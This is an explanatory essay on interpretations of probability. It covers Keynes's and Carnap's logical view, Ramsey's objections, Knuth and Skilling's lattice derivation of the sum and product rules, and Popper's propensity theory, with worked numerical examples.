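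How much this matters depends on how many objects there are. If there are only ten ravens, "all ravens are black" means that the first is black, and the second, and so on, and propositional logic can express that. Chapman gives an example that he thinks is beyond probability theory. We believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father, but tests show with probability 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and with probability 0.99 that Harold is, and the probability that Arthur and Harold are the same animal is 0.01. By the sum rule, the probability that Arthur is not the father, or Harold is not, or they are the same animal is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01. Edward therefore has two fathers with probability at least 0.97, and the general belief has a probability of at most 0.03. We need predicate logic to see that the general belief conflicts with two fathers, but the rest of the calculation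 needs only probability theory. According to *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, he gives no specific problem where probability theory leads to a wrong conclusion.

Statements about infinitely many objects are harder. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident past sunrises should make us that the sun will rise again. If every possible rate of sunrise is equally probable at the start, then after n sunrises the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten. But the probability that the sun will rise on all of the next hundred days is then only 11/111, or about 10%, and the probability that it will rise forever is 0, however many sunrises we have seen. The physicist Harold Jeffreys avoided this zero by giving the law "it always rises" a starting probability of 1/2, which makes it 11/12 probable after ten sunrises.

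Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, admits this starting value of 1/2 is arbitrary, but defends Jaynes's view as an answer to David Hume's problem of induction. Hume had argued that neither logic nor experience can justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Costa thinks we should instead ask which plausibilities are most consistent with what we know. On this view, Bayes' theorem is a rule of consistency, and refuting a theory is the extreme case where the evidence lowers its plausibility to zero.

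This is a good account of how to revise beliefs, but it doesn't get rid of Hume's problem. Costa defines coherence as the internal consistency of our credences as we update them. The robot that gives every sequence of sunrises the same probability is consistent, but after a million sunrises it still gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 1/2. To do better, it needs the information that past and future sunrises have something in common, and Hume's question was how we could know that.

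## Can one statement imply another to a degree?

Jaynes treated probability as an extension of logic, but his probabilities still described a reasoner, the robot. Ordinary implication holds whether or not anyone thinks about it. For example, "the patient has measles" implies "the patient has measles or mumps". On the logical interpretation of probability, evidence that falls short of proof implies a conclusion to a lesser degree, and a probability measures that degree.

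### Keynes's relation

*A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) gave this view its best-known early statement. Suppose h is a set of premises and a is a conclusion. If knowing h would justify a rational belief in a of degree α, then a "probability-relation" of degree α holds between a and h. Keynes compared probability to distance, since a place is distant only from some other place and a statement is probable only relative to some premises. When we simply call an opinion probable, we leave the premises unstated, just as we leave the starting point unstated when we say that a town is three miles away.

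The comparison also applies when the evidence changes. In the medical example, the illness has a probability of 15% given the test result and the three starting figures. If a scan then rules the illness out, its probability given all the evidence is 0, but the 15% was not a mistake. Keynes thought that denying the earlier probability would be as absurd as reaching the town and denying it had ever been three miles away.

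A probability-relation differs from ordinary implication in two ways. First, if a implies b and a is true, we can assert b and forget about a. If a only makes b probable, we have to keep mentioning a, because b may have a different probability on other premises. Second, if a implies b, a and c together also imply b, whatever c is. But a can make b probable while a and c together make it improbable, as in the example of the positive test and the scan.

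So there is a relation for every set of premises, and the doctor needs a separate rule for choosing which one to use. Carnap, who later developed the logical reading, required a person to use their total evidence, the strongest statement they are certain of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey objected that we may learn something without becoming certain of any new statement. A doctor who thinks they hear a faint heart murmur becomes more confident that there is one, but may not be certain of anything new to add to the premises.

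Keynes insisted that the relations are objective. When we say that Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we mean that a connection as real as the one in a proof holds between his evidence and his conclusion, not just that we feel inclined to agree with him. Our interests and circumstances influence which premises we start from, but once the premises are fixed, our opinions do not affect what is probable. Keynes also thought that nobody could define the relation in simpler terms, and that we have to recognise it directly.

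### Ramsey's reply

Ramsey replied that no such relations seemed to exist. "I do not perceive them," he wrote, and he suspected that others did not either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two statements. Everyone knew the general laws, such as the sum and product rules, but hardly anyone could give a particular value. He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but nobody being able to tell whether an object was round or square.

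Ramsey added that people do not agree about very simple statements, where a logical relation should be easiest to see. Everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, though the evidence behind that figure is so complicated that nobody can state it exactly. Yet nobody claims to know what probability "This is red" gives to "That is red". If someone asked Ramsey for that number, he would imagine that one of the statements was all he knew and guess how confident he would then be of the other, rather than contemplate the two and look for a relation.

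A relation can exist even when people fail to see it. Few people can see at a glance that Euclid's axioms imply Pythagoras's theorem, but someone can write out a proof, and anyone who doubts the theorem can check it line by line. Keynes had no comparable procedure for most degrees of probability, so two people who saw different relations had no way to settle their disagreement.

Ramsey found a second version of the theory more plausible. In this version, an ordinary logical relation that anyone can recognise might justify a certain degree of belief. For example, the premise might list a thousand cases of a generalisation, and the conclusion might be one more case. He rejected this version too, because it would be hard to say which logical relations justify which degrees, and any decision would be arbitrary. Carnap tried to work out a very similar theory and ran into the same problem.

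### Carnap's calculation

According to *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Carnap originally hoped to find a single correct number for how far any statement supports another. As with implication, we would work this out from the meanings of the two statements, without asking whether either is true.

Carnap began with very simple artificial languages. Suppose that a language has names for three individuals, a, b and c, and one property, F. We can think of three ravens, with F meaning "is black". A complete description says of each raven whether it is black, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete descriptions. If we give each description a weight, the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h is

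weight of the descriptions where h and e are both true / weight of the descriptions where e is true.

The numbers then depend entirely on the weights. The table compares equal weights with the ones Carnap preferred.

| Black ravens | Number of descriptions | Equal weights, each | Carnap's weights, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

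Before we look at any ravens, the probability that raven c is black is 1/2 under either set of weights. If we then see that raven a is black, equal weights leave that probability at 1/2, which is why Carnap rejected them.

Under Carnap's weights, the descriptions where a is black have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2. Those where a and c are both black total 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Learning that a is black therefore raises the probability that c is black from 1/2 to (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Learning that b is also black raises it to 3/4.

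Carnap chose these weights because the names of the ravens do not matter. "Only a is black" and "only b is black" describe worlds that differ only in the ravens' names. He therefore gave equal weight to each of the four possible numbers of black ravens, and divided each weight equally among the descriptions with that number. Worlds where the ravens are all alike get more weight than they would if every description had the same weight, which is why seeing one raven tells us something about the next.

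The trouble is that infinitely many other weights also allow learning from experience. Carnap defended his choice as simple and natural, but neither quality makes it a matter of logic. He later accepted a whole range of methods. If s individuals have been examined, and s₁ of them were of a certain kind out of k possible kinds, then the probability that the next one is of that kind is

(s₁ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

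where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly we learn. With two kinds, black and not black, λ = 2 gives the same answers as the weights in the table above.

| λ | Next raven black, after 1 black raven | Next raven black, after 10 black ravens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

All three rows follow from the same axioms, and the meanings of "raven" and "black" don't determine which row to use. Two people with different values of λ can disagree on the same evidence, as the two doctors did. Carnap's formula narrows their choice, but they must still choose λ. For every λ, the probability that all of infinitely many ravens are black stays at 0 however many black ones we see, as it did for Laplace's sunrises.

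The numbers also depend on the language. Suppose our language can describe each raven as large or small, which gives four kinds of raven. Under Carnap's original recipe, seeing that a is black then raises the probability that c is black only to 3/5, not 2/3, even though we have not learned the size of any raven. According to *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Carnap later suggested an axiom under which adding a new family of properties, such as sizes, changes nothing. That axiom rules out his original weights, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide a single family. With λ = 2, one black raven makes the next one black with probability 2/3 if the colours are "black" and "not black", but 5/9 if they are "black", "grey" and "any other colour".

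The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Carnap's symmetry axioms are hardly truths of logic. It reports Terrence Fine's argument that adding further symmetries, seemingly just as plausible, would lead to a contradiction. It also cites Imre Lakatos's point that science keeps changing its vocabulary, so each new term could change how well old evidence supports an old theory, although that support was supposed to depend on logic alone.

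### Statements as sets of possibilities

The physicists Kevin Knuth and John Skilling kept the idea of a degree of implication but did not try to compute it from a language. They asked why it should obey the sum and product rules, which Carnap had built in by using weights that add up and dividing one by another.

Knuth, in *Deriving Laws from Ordering Relations*, takes an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Somebody may have stolen the Queen of Hearts's tarts, and there are three possibilities: Alice did, the Knave of Hearts did, or no one did. Knuth (2009), in *Measuring on Lattices*, calls any set of such possibilities a statement. If we have ruled out only that no one stole the tarts, what we know is the set containing Alice and the Knave. Apart from the empty set, which is a contradiction, there are seven statements:

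- at the top, "Alice, the Knave or no one";
- in the middle, "Alice or the Knave", "Alice or no one" and "the Knave or no one";
- at the bottom, "Alice", "the Knave" and "no one".

A statement implies every statement that contains it. "Alice" implies "Alice or the Knave", which implies "Alice, the Knave or no one". Once we put the contradiction back at the bottom, the statements form what mathematicians call a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have an "or" and an "and". Deduction goes up the lattice, from precise statements to vaguer ones, but inference goes down, from the vague statement we know to the precise one we want. Implication fails in that direction, because "Alice or the Knave" does not imply "Alice".

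We can write ordinary implication as a number that is 1 when one statement implies another and 0 when it does not. In *Lattice Duality*, Knuth (2004) keeps every 1 but replaces some of the 0s with numbers between 0 and 1.

| Evidence | Conclusion | Yes-or-no implication | Degree of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice or the Knave | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | The Knave | 0 | 0 |
| Alice or the Knave | Alice | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |

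The second and third rows have the same number in ordinary logic, although "Alice" rules out the Knave completely and "Alice or the Knave" partly implies "Alice". The degree of implication is different in the two cases.

### Why the numbers add

Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, first give each statement a single number, and leave evidence until later. They assume that the number for "x or y", when x and y exclude each other, depends only on the numbers for x and y. We can write it x ⊕ y, where ⊕ is some unknown way of combining numbers. They then make three demands:

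1. A statement gets a larger number than any other statement that implies it.
2. If x has a smaller number than y, then "x or z" has a smaller number than "y or z", for any z that excludes them both.
3. Grouping makes no difference, so (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).

These demands do not require the combining rule to be addition. Suppose someone gives Alice 1, the Knave 4 and "no one" 25, and combines numbers with a rule ⊕ that adds their square roots and squares the result. "Alice or the Knave" then gets 1 ⊕ 4 = (1 + 2)² = 9. Grouping makes no difference, because combining Alice and the Knave first gives 9 ⊕ 25 = (3 + 5)² = 64, and combining the Knave and "no one" first gives 1 ⊕ 49 = (1 + 7)² = 64. But if we rescale by taking the square root of every number, the combining rule becomes addition.

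| Statement | Original number | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| The Knave | 4 | 2 |
| No one | 25 | 5 |
| Alice or the Knave | 9 | 3 |
| Alice or no one | 36 | 6 |
| The Knave or no one | 49 | 7 |
| Alice, the Knave or no one | 64 | 8 |

Knuth and Skilling prove that any rule that meets these requirements is addition on some scale. Their proof works like weighing a stone on a balance with a supply of identical pebbles.

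1. Take many statements that exclude each other and all have the same number. Joining them one at a time with "or" gives larger and larger numbers, and since only the order matters, we can rename these numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because grouping makes no difference, joining two pebbles to three pebbles gives the same result as counting out five. So ⊕ is addition for the pebbles.
2. Now take a different statement, the stone, and compare several copies of it with the pebbles. If three stones balance five pebbles, the only number for the stone that fits is 5/3. The second demand makes these comparisons reliable, since adding the same thing to both sides never tips the balance the other way.
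3. If no number of stones ever balances a number of pebbles exactly, the comparisons still place the stone between two fractions, and more copies bring the fractions closer together. We can put the stone anywhere in the remaining gap without upsetting the order.
4. Repeat this with a third kind of statement, a fourth, and so on.

When x and y overlap, we subtract the overlap once, as with the die.

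The second demand also excludes a serious rival, the rule that gives "x or y" the larger of the two numbers. Under this rule, "Alice or the Knave" would be exactly as probable as "the Knave". The rule is the counterpart of Dubois and Prade's for "and", but we can exclude it without assuming smoothness. It passes the grouping test, but if z's number is larger than both x's and y's, then "x or z" and "y or z" both get z's number, even when x and y have different numbers, which violates the second demand.

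The proof needs many statements. The lattice about the tarts has only three basic possibilities, which is far too few, so Knuth and Skilling allow arbitrarily many. Halpern's twelve-state world showed that Cox also needed many. Knuth and Skilling's theorem is therefore best understood as describing a single method of combining numbers that would work for any collection of statements, however large.

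The assumption they made before the three demands is easier to doubt. Knuth argues that the number for "x or y" must depend on the numbers for x and y, because otherwise the numbers "could not possibly reflect the underlying lattice structure". But suppose a fairly reliable witness tells us that either Alice or the Knave took the tarts. We might give each of the three possibilities 0.1, "Alice or the Knave" 0.6, each of the other pairs 0.2, and the top statement 1. Each statement has a larger number than those that imply it, so these numbers reflect the order of the lattice. But 0.1 ⊕ 0.1 would have to be both 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who finds these numbers reasonable rejects the assumption that the number for an "or" comes from the numbers of its parts, without making a mistake about the lattice.

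### Why the degrees multiply

We get from single numbers to degrees of implication by bringing in the evidence. For any fixed evidence, Knuth and Skilling make the same demands as before, so the degrees are additive. They still need a rule for how the degrees change when the evidence changes.

The statement "Alice, the Knave or no one" can be narrowed to "Alice or the Knave", and then to "Alice". The degree to which the first statement implies the last should depend on the degrees to which each statement implies the next. In a chain of three steps, combining the first two degrees first gives the same result as combining the last two first. By the theorem just proved, the degrees for the steps therefore add on some scale.

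The second scale cannot be the one we already have, because the existing scale makes the degrees of alternatives add and we can no longer change it. So we have to find out how the two scales are related.

- Suppose that on the scale for steps, "Alice" has the value ξ, "the Knave" has η and "Alice or the Knave" has ζ, all on the same evidence.
- Let Ψ be the function that converts the scale for steps to the scale for alternatives. By the sum rule, Ψ(ξ) + Ψ(η) = Ψ(ζ).
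- Adding an earlier step to the chain increases all three values by the same amount, τ. The sum rule must still hold on the new evidence, so Ψ(ξ + τ) + Ψ(η + τ) = Ψ(ζ + τ), for every τ.

An exponential function satisfies this, because adding τ multiplies all three terms by the same factor. Knuth and Skilling prove that no other kind of function does. The scale for steps is therefore the logarithm of the scale for alternatives, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. This gives the chain rule. If x implies y and y implies z, then

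(x|z) = (x|y) × (y|z).

With the square roots in the table above, the top statement implies "Alice or the Knave" to degree 3/8, and "Alice or the Knave" implies "Alice" to degree 1/3. The top statement implies "Alice" to degree 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8.

The product rule for any statements takes two more steps. By the sum rule, with x as the evidence,

(x|x) + (y|x) = (x or y|x) + (x and y|x).

Since x implies both x and "x or y", the first term on each side is 1, and so (y|x) = (x and y|x). In other words, x implies y exactly as strongly as it implies "x and y". Now apply the chain rule to x, "x and y", and "x and y and z", and use this result to shorten each term:

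(y and z|x) = (z|x and y) × (y|x).

Knuth and Skilling sum up all the rules in one formula. The degree to which t implies x is the number assigned to "x and t" divided by the number assigned to t, so probabilities are proportions. The same ratio appears in Carnap's calculation, and in the medical example it is 90/585. Knuth and Skilling remark that this is essentially the old frequency definition, successes divided by trials, but in an abstract form that avoids the difficulty with events that happen only once.

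### What the derivation leaves out

Cox derived the sum rule from the behaviour of "not". Knuth and Skilling derive it without using "not", so their result also covers collections of statements that don't include negation. They don't need to assume that "x or y" has the same number as "y or x", because this follows from their other assumptions.

Knuth and Skilling also do without continuity and differentiability, the two smoothness assumptions in Cox's proof. Knuth's earlier papers had relied on János Aczél's standard solution of the grouping equation, which assumes continuity. Knuth and Skilling show that continuity is a convenience by constructing a scale without it. They write each number in binary and read the same digits in base three, so 101.011 goes from 5 3/8 to 10 4/27. This keeps the order of the numbers but leaves gaps everywhere, and the sum rule still works if we convert back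 before adding. They argue that we could not tell from any finite set of observations whether a scale has infinitely fine gaps, so the rules of inference should not depend on whether it does.

They conclude that betting arguments like de Finetti's are unnecessary, and that supporting a strong argument with a weak one is a tactical error because sceptics will attack the weak one. Carnap had moved in the opposite direction. As *Logical (Conditional) Probability* explains, he came to insist that degrees of confirmation should be fit for making decisions, and one of his axioms excludes gambles that can lose but never win. His caution seems justified, because someone could accept the whole derivation of how numbers must combine to represent a lattice and still ask why their own confidence, or the prices they pay for tickets, should match those numbers. The Dutch book argument at least gives them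 a reason.

### Implication and "if"

The degree to which one statement implies another is a different number from the probability that the "if … then" statement connecting them is true, though the phrase "degree of implication" makes them sound the same.

On a roll of a fair die, "even" implies "six" to degree 1/3, because one of the three even faces is a six. In logic, "if even, then six" normally means "not even, or six", which is true when the die lands 1, 3, 5 or 6 and so has probability 2/3. The degree and the probability can differ much more than this. "Six" rules out "one", so it implies "one" to degree 0, but "not six, or one" is true on five faces and has probability 5/6. An "if" statement read this way is probable whenever its first part is improbable.

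The two numbers are connected by the formula

P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)).

For "even" and "six", this gives 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The probability of the "if" statement is never lower than the conditional probability, and the two are equal when P(B|A) is 1. People may confuse them because ordinary logic deals only with that case. The mathematician Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, makes one direction of this agreement a rule and proves the other. If B is certain given A, then "if A, then B" is certain. If "if A, then B" is certain and A has a probability above 0, then B is certain given A. When B is not certain given A, neither number can replace the other. A doctor needs P(ill | positive), which is about 15% in the medical example, not the probability of "not positive, or ill", which is about 95%.

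### Does implication do better than belief?

Knuth (2016), in *A Modern History of Probability Theory*, distinguishes three things a probability could measure: a degree of truth, a degree of rational belief or a degree of implication. Knuth prefers the third and places Keynes with Laplace, Jeffreys and Cox under the second, although the physicist Anthony Garrett had read Keynes as meaning implication. Keynes's text supports both readings, because he treats the relation between premises and conclusion as objective and logical but measures its degree by the rational belief it justifies.

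The main argument against interpreting probability as belief comes from the astronomer Jeffrey Scargle. If probability measures truth or belief, then we cannot give a probability above 0 to a model that we know is only an approximation. Suppose an astronomer compares two models of a planet's orbit, a circle and an ellipse, knowing that the pull of other planets keeps the orbit from being exactly either shape. Their belief in each model should therefore be 0, and by the product rule no observation can raise it. Yet astronomers routinely compare such models, and may well conclude that the data favour the ellipse by 99 to 1.

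If probability is read as a degree of implication, the statement "the orbit is one of these two shapes", together with the data, implies "it is an ellipse" to degree 0.99, and nobody has to believe that the orbit is one of the two. Knuth concludes that nobody can make such inferences honestly or consistently while thinking of probability as truth or belief.

That is too strong, because a believer can also suppose that one of the two models is right and ask how confident they would then be of each. Ramsey described this procedure when he said he would imagine that one statement was all he knew. Keynes also allowed for it, since his premises could be a reasoner's "actual or hypothetical" knowledge, including assumptions that nobody accepts. The 0.99 is then a degree of belief given the supposition, which the person need not believe.

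If the believer's credence in "one of the two shapes" is 0, the ratio that usually defines conditional probability is 0/0. To avoid this, they can treat conditional credence as basic, as Popper did with conditional probability, or set up the problem so that only the two models are on the list. Knuth and Skilling do the second, since their formula also divides by the number for the evidence, and they say that their states belong to a model of the world, not to the world itself. The believer can also change the statement to "The ellipse predicts the planet's position more closely than the circle does", which may well be true, so they can believe it to any degree.

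Scargle's argument is a good reason not to call 0.99 the probability that the orbit really is an ellipse. It is not a reason to prefer implication to belief, because both readings depend on the same supposition. Before using the ellipse to aim a telescope, the astronomer also needs to judge how far wrong it could be, and that judgement is a belief about the planet.

### What fixes the degrees?

The numbers 1, 2 and 5 for Alice, the Knave and no one were arbitrary. The rules derived here, like Kolmogorov's axioms, allow any positive numbers. Knuth cites a general theorem by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota that in a lattice like this one, we can choose the numbers for the basic possibilities freely, and those numbers determine all the others. Knuth accepts that the rules therefore do not determine prior probabilities, and that finding them requires further principles, such as Jaynes's symmetry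 arguments or maximum entropy. Knuth and Skilling say that the choice depends on insight into the particular application.

They do derive one such principle. If we have starting numbers u₁, u₂ and so on, and learn something that the new numbers w₁, w₂ and so on must satisfy, we should choose the new numbers that minimise

w₁ ln(w₁/u₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/u₂) + …

when each set adds up to 1. This quantity measures how far the new numbers have moved from the old ones. Suppose that new information requires "Alice or the Knave" to have probability 0.9. Starting from 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, the rule gives Alice 0.3, the Knave 0.6 and no one 0.1. Starting from 1/3 each, it gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The rule tells us how to move, but the result still depends on where we started.

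If we start by giving every possibility the same number, the result depends on how we list the possibilities, as it did with Carnap's ravens and Jaynes's cubes.

Unlike ordinary implication, a degree of implication depends on starting numbers that someone has to choose. "Alice" implies "Alice or the Knave" because of what the statements mean, but how far "Alice or the Knave" implies "Alice" depends on the numbers we gave them. The degree of implication is a credence in Ramsey's sense if those numbers came from a person's confidence, and a frequency if they came from counting thefts at court. The lattice derivation explains why all these quantities obey the same rules, but it doesn't give us the objective relation that Keynes believed in, which was supposed to hold once we had fixed the premises.

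Some philosophers keep Keynes's objective relation but drop the claim that it belongs to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the evidential interpretation. In a criminal investigation, for example, there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence supports each suspect's guilt, even if neither logic nor anyone's opinion settles it. This avoids Carnap's trouble with artificial languages, but Ramsey's complaint still applies, since two detectives who disagree about the strength of the evidence have no agreed way to find out who is right.

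### Partial entailment without a derivation

Swanson also treats probability as a degree of implication, but adopts the addition and multiplication rules without trying to justify them, and refers readers elsewhere for a justification. The basic unit is an "inductive statement", which consists of a set of premises X, a conclusion φ and a number p between 0 and 1. It means that X partially entails φ, to degree p.

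The aim is a system that works like modern logic, where we can study inference in two ways. We can write proofs, moving from sentence to sentence by fixed rules, or we can check that the conclusion is true in every possible situation where the premises are true. A theorem of Kurt Gödel shows that the two methods agree. Swanson proves a similar result for probability. Proofs in this system use nine rules for deriving inductive statements from one another, and the possible situations come in collections, with a weight on each situation. These collections are much like Carnap's eight descriptions, but they aren't restricted to simple languages. A statement can be derived from the premises by the rules exactly when it holds in all the weighted collections that fit the premises.

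In this system the starting numbers are explicit premises that we have to supply. From "1% of such patients are ill" and the two facts about the test, written as inductive statements, we can derive that a positive result makes illness about 15% probable. Without the 1%, we can't derive any such number. Ramsey similarly compared a person's original expectations to the premises of an argument.

Swanson's system also answers much, though perhaps not all, of Chapman's complaint that probability theory extends only propositional logic. Its language includes "all" and "some" and can express any statement of modern mathematics, so a sentence like "all men are mortal" can be a premise or a conclusion with a probability. But the inductive statements themselves are not sentences of the language, so we cannot directly put one inside another sentence, as in "every town has a 20% chance of rain".

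A formal language lets Swanson state the principle of indifference exactly, which Kolmogorov's axioms cannot do because they deal only with sets and their probabilities. The formulation involves permuting the symbols of the language, much as Jaynes swapped the labels on the boxes. Swanson considers the principle, stated this way, as free from paradox as any other proven theorem. But the principle applies only to problems already written in symbols, and the cube factory puzzle was about which description to write down.

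Swanson leaves open whether partial entailment is a logical, evidential or purely subjective relation, and the mathematics is the same in each case. But every probability in the system relates a conclusion to premises, so Swanson holds that the system is incompatible with physical interpretations of probability, whether based on frequencies or propensities. For example, the probability that a radium atom will decay today would have to be a relation between the sentence "it decays today" and other sentences about the atom. A physicist may object that the atom's chance of decaying does not depend on any sentences.

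## Is the number a physical tendency?

A physicist who thinks that an atom's chance of decaying does not depend on any sentences has to say what it does depend on. Popper thought it depends on the physical situation, which has a propensity, or tendency, to produce an outcome whether or not anyone has evidence about it. He came to this view late, having defended the frequency interpretation in his first book, published in German in 1934.

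### Why Popper gave up frequencies

Physicists give a particular radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. Von Mises had to treat this as a statement about a long series of atoms, but Popper wanted to take it literally, as a statement about the single atom. According to *Karl Popper's Forgotten Role in the Quantum Debate* (2018), he developed the propensity reading around 1953, and it was first presented publicly at a symposium in Bristol in April 1957. He wrote in 1959 that his first motive, in both time and importance, had been the interpretation of quantum theory.

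Popper (1983) made his most careful argument with dice, in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, a book he wrote mostly in the 1950s. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands six a quarter of the time, except that two or three of the throws use a fair die. If three of 10,000 throws are fair, we should expect sixes in 24.9975% of all the throws, which is indistinguishable from 25% in practice. The fair throws belong to this series, so a frequency theorist seems to have to give each of them a 1/4 probability of landing six, even though the probability with a fair die is 1/6.

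The frequency theorist can answer that the fair throws also form a class of their own. But that class has only three members, so the frequency of sixes in it must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, not 1/6. The theorist can then appeal to a long imaginary series of throws with the fair die. Popper said he would once have given this answer himself, and wondered how it could ever have satisfied him. Each fair throw belongs to both the real series and the imaginary one, and the only reason to prefer the imaginary one is that its throws are all made in the same way, with a fair die.

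So the frequency theorist must add the rule that a series counts only if the same conditions produce all its members. Popper thought this seemingly small repair replaced the theory with a different one, because if the conditions determine which series counts, the probability belongs to the conditions. A throw then has its probability because of how it was produced, regardless of the throws around it, and even if nobody repeats it.

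Popper also used the example against subjectivists. Suppose we know that three of the 10,000 throws are fair, but not which three. It is then reasonable to bet on every throw as if a six had probability 1/4, although for three of them the probability is really 1/6. Popper concluded that "probability" cannot mean a reasonable betting price. This is less convincing, because a subjectivist can have a credence of about 1/4 that throw 57 is a six and a credence of 1/6 that it is a six given that it is a fair throw. But the subjectivist lacks a physical fact that makes 1/6 the right credence about a fair throw.

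### The die or the throw?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea before Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit. It would show itself fully only in an endless series of throws. Peirce attributed this property to the die, while Popper attributed it to the whole set-up, including how the die is thrown and the surface it lands on.

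Popper held that a propensity belongs to a relation between things, and his example was a penny. On a tennis court it lands heads about half the time. On soft sand or mud the same penny sometimes comes to rest upright, so heads and tails both become less probable. If it stood upright after one toss in five and otherwise favoured neither side, heads would have probability 2/5. Popper compared propensities to Newtonian forces, since the gravitational force on a stone depends on the Earth as well as on the stone.

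Popper thought an experiment in physics showed the same thing. When physicists send particles one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, the pattern that builds up on a screen behind it is not the sum of the patterns they get with one slit open at a time. Popper held that each particle goes through only one slit, but that opening the other changes its propensities to reach different points on the screen. He called the experiment something like a decisive test against the purely statistical reading. It suggests that the probabilities depend on the whole apparatus, but a frequency theorist who has accepted Popper's extra rule can agree with that.

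The set-up is harder to identify outside a laboratory or a casino. Miller (2007), in *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones* (*Three Steps from Frequencies to Propensities*), quotes the discussion at Bristol, where the philosopher A. J. Ayer said he could see what the propensities belonged to for a die but not for a horse race. Richard Braithwaite replied that he would not apply them to horse races. Popper, who was not there, later wrote that people betting on a horse may want to know its propensity to do well against its competitors.

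### One throw or many?

Philosophers now divide propensity theories into long-run and single-case theories. In a long-run theory, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. In a single-case theory, it is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Popper's early theory was a long-run theory that referred to limits. Ian Hacking's and Donald Gillies's theories are also long-run, but they refer to long, finite series instead. Ronald Giere, James Fetzer and David Miller hold single-case theories, as Popper did in his late lectures, *A World of Propensities* (1990).

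The two kinds of theory give the number 1/6 different jobs. The table compares them for Popper's two dice.

| | Fair die | Loaded die |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run theory: what the set-up tends to produce | Sixes in about 1/6 of many throws | Sixes in about 1/4 of many throws |
| Long-run theory: strength of the tendency | Extremely strong | Extremely strong |
| Single-case theory: what the set-up tends to produce | A six on this throw | A six on this throw |
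| Single-case theory: strength of the tendency | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In a long-run theory, 1/6 is part of the description of the result, and the tendency to produce that result is almost as strong as possible. The number 1/6 measures the strength of the tendency only in a single-case theory.

Popper did not always separate a tendency to produce certain frequencies from a tendency in the single case. Miller finds at least two places, one in 1957 and one in 1990, where Popper recommended both readings at once. Miller thinks the single-case reading is the real advance on the frequency reading. A tendency to produce certain frequencies concerns many throws, nearly all of them different events from the one we are asking about, so the probability of this throw cannot measure that tendency.

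Miller goes further and drops the requirement that the conditions be repeatable. A person's propensity to die on 15 March next year depends on their age, their health, the actions of other people and much else. Small causes can have large effects, so almost anything that can influence the person by then may matter. Miller concludes that such a propensity belongs to the state of the whole universe at the time. The view suits future events best. Applying it backwards, for example to the probability that a person who tested positive was already ill, leads to a difficulty called Humphreys' paradox.

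### Is "propensity" only a word?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who complain that propensities explain little. The complaint resembles a scene in a Molière play, where a candidate doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. If we ask why a die lands six in about a sixth of its throws, it hardly helps to hear that the set-up has a propensity to make it do so. Christopher Hitchcock adds that calling the property a propensity does little to tell us what it is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise calls it a "mysterious property".

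Popper expected this complaint and replied that "force" had once sounded just as empty. Forces are hidden too, and the word suggests a human push. Physicists kept the concept because forces explain the accelerations they observe, and Popper thought propensities explain frequencies in the same way. He added that we already treat probabilities as tendencies when we make predictions. For example, it is possible that an earthquake will destroy every house between the 13th parallels tomorrow, and no others. We can't predict anything from that possibility alone, but once we judge its probability to be tiny, we predict that it will not happen.

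The comparison with force is only partly successful. Newton also gave a law for calculating the gravitational force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, so we can predict the force between bodies nobody has yet observed together. The idea of a propensity includes no such law. Quantum theory supplies one for atoms, and Popper said his interpretation should be judged by its success there. Nobody has a similar law for horses, and saying a horse has a propensity of 0.3 to win adds little to saying that 0.3 is the chance we give it.

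Miller replies to critics of this kind that Popper was proposing a physical, or perhaps metaphysical, hypothesis, not analysing the meaning of the word "probability". This is a fair answer to someone who demands a definition, but a physical hypothesis also needs tests.

### Testing a tendency

If a die lands six on one throw, its propensity to do so could have been anything except 0. Gillies, who defends a long-run theory in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), objects that claims about single cases are therefore untestable and make a scientific theory metaphysical.

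Miller answers with Bernoulli's theorem, a seventeenth-century result about repeated trials. If the propensity for a six is 1/6 on every throw and the throws are independent, the sum and product rules give a propensity for each possible result of a series of throws. The table shows how the propensity for the share of sixes to fall within one percentage point of 1/6 grows with the number of throws.

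| Throws | Propensity for the share to be within 0.01 of 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

If 10,000 throws gave 2,500 sixes, we would reject the hypothesis. We need a rule that lets us treat very small probabilities as if they were 0. Miller admits this, but says that the frequency theory needs such a rule too.

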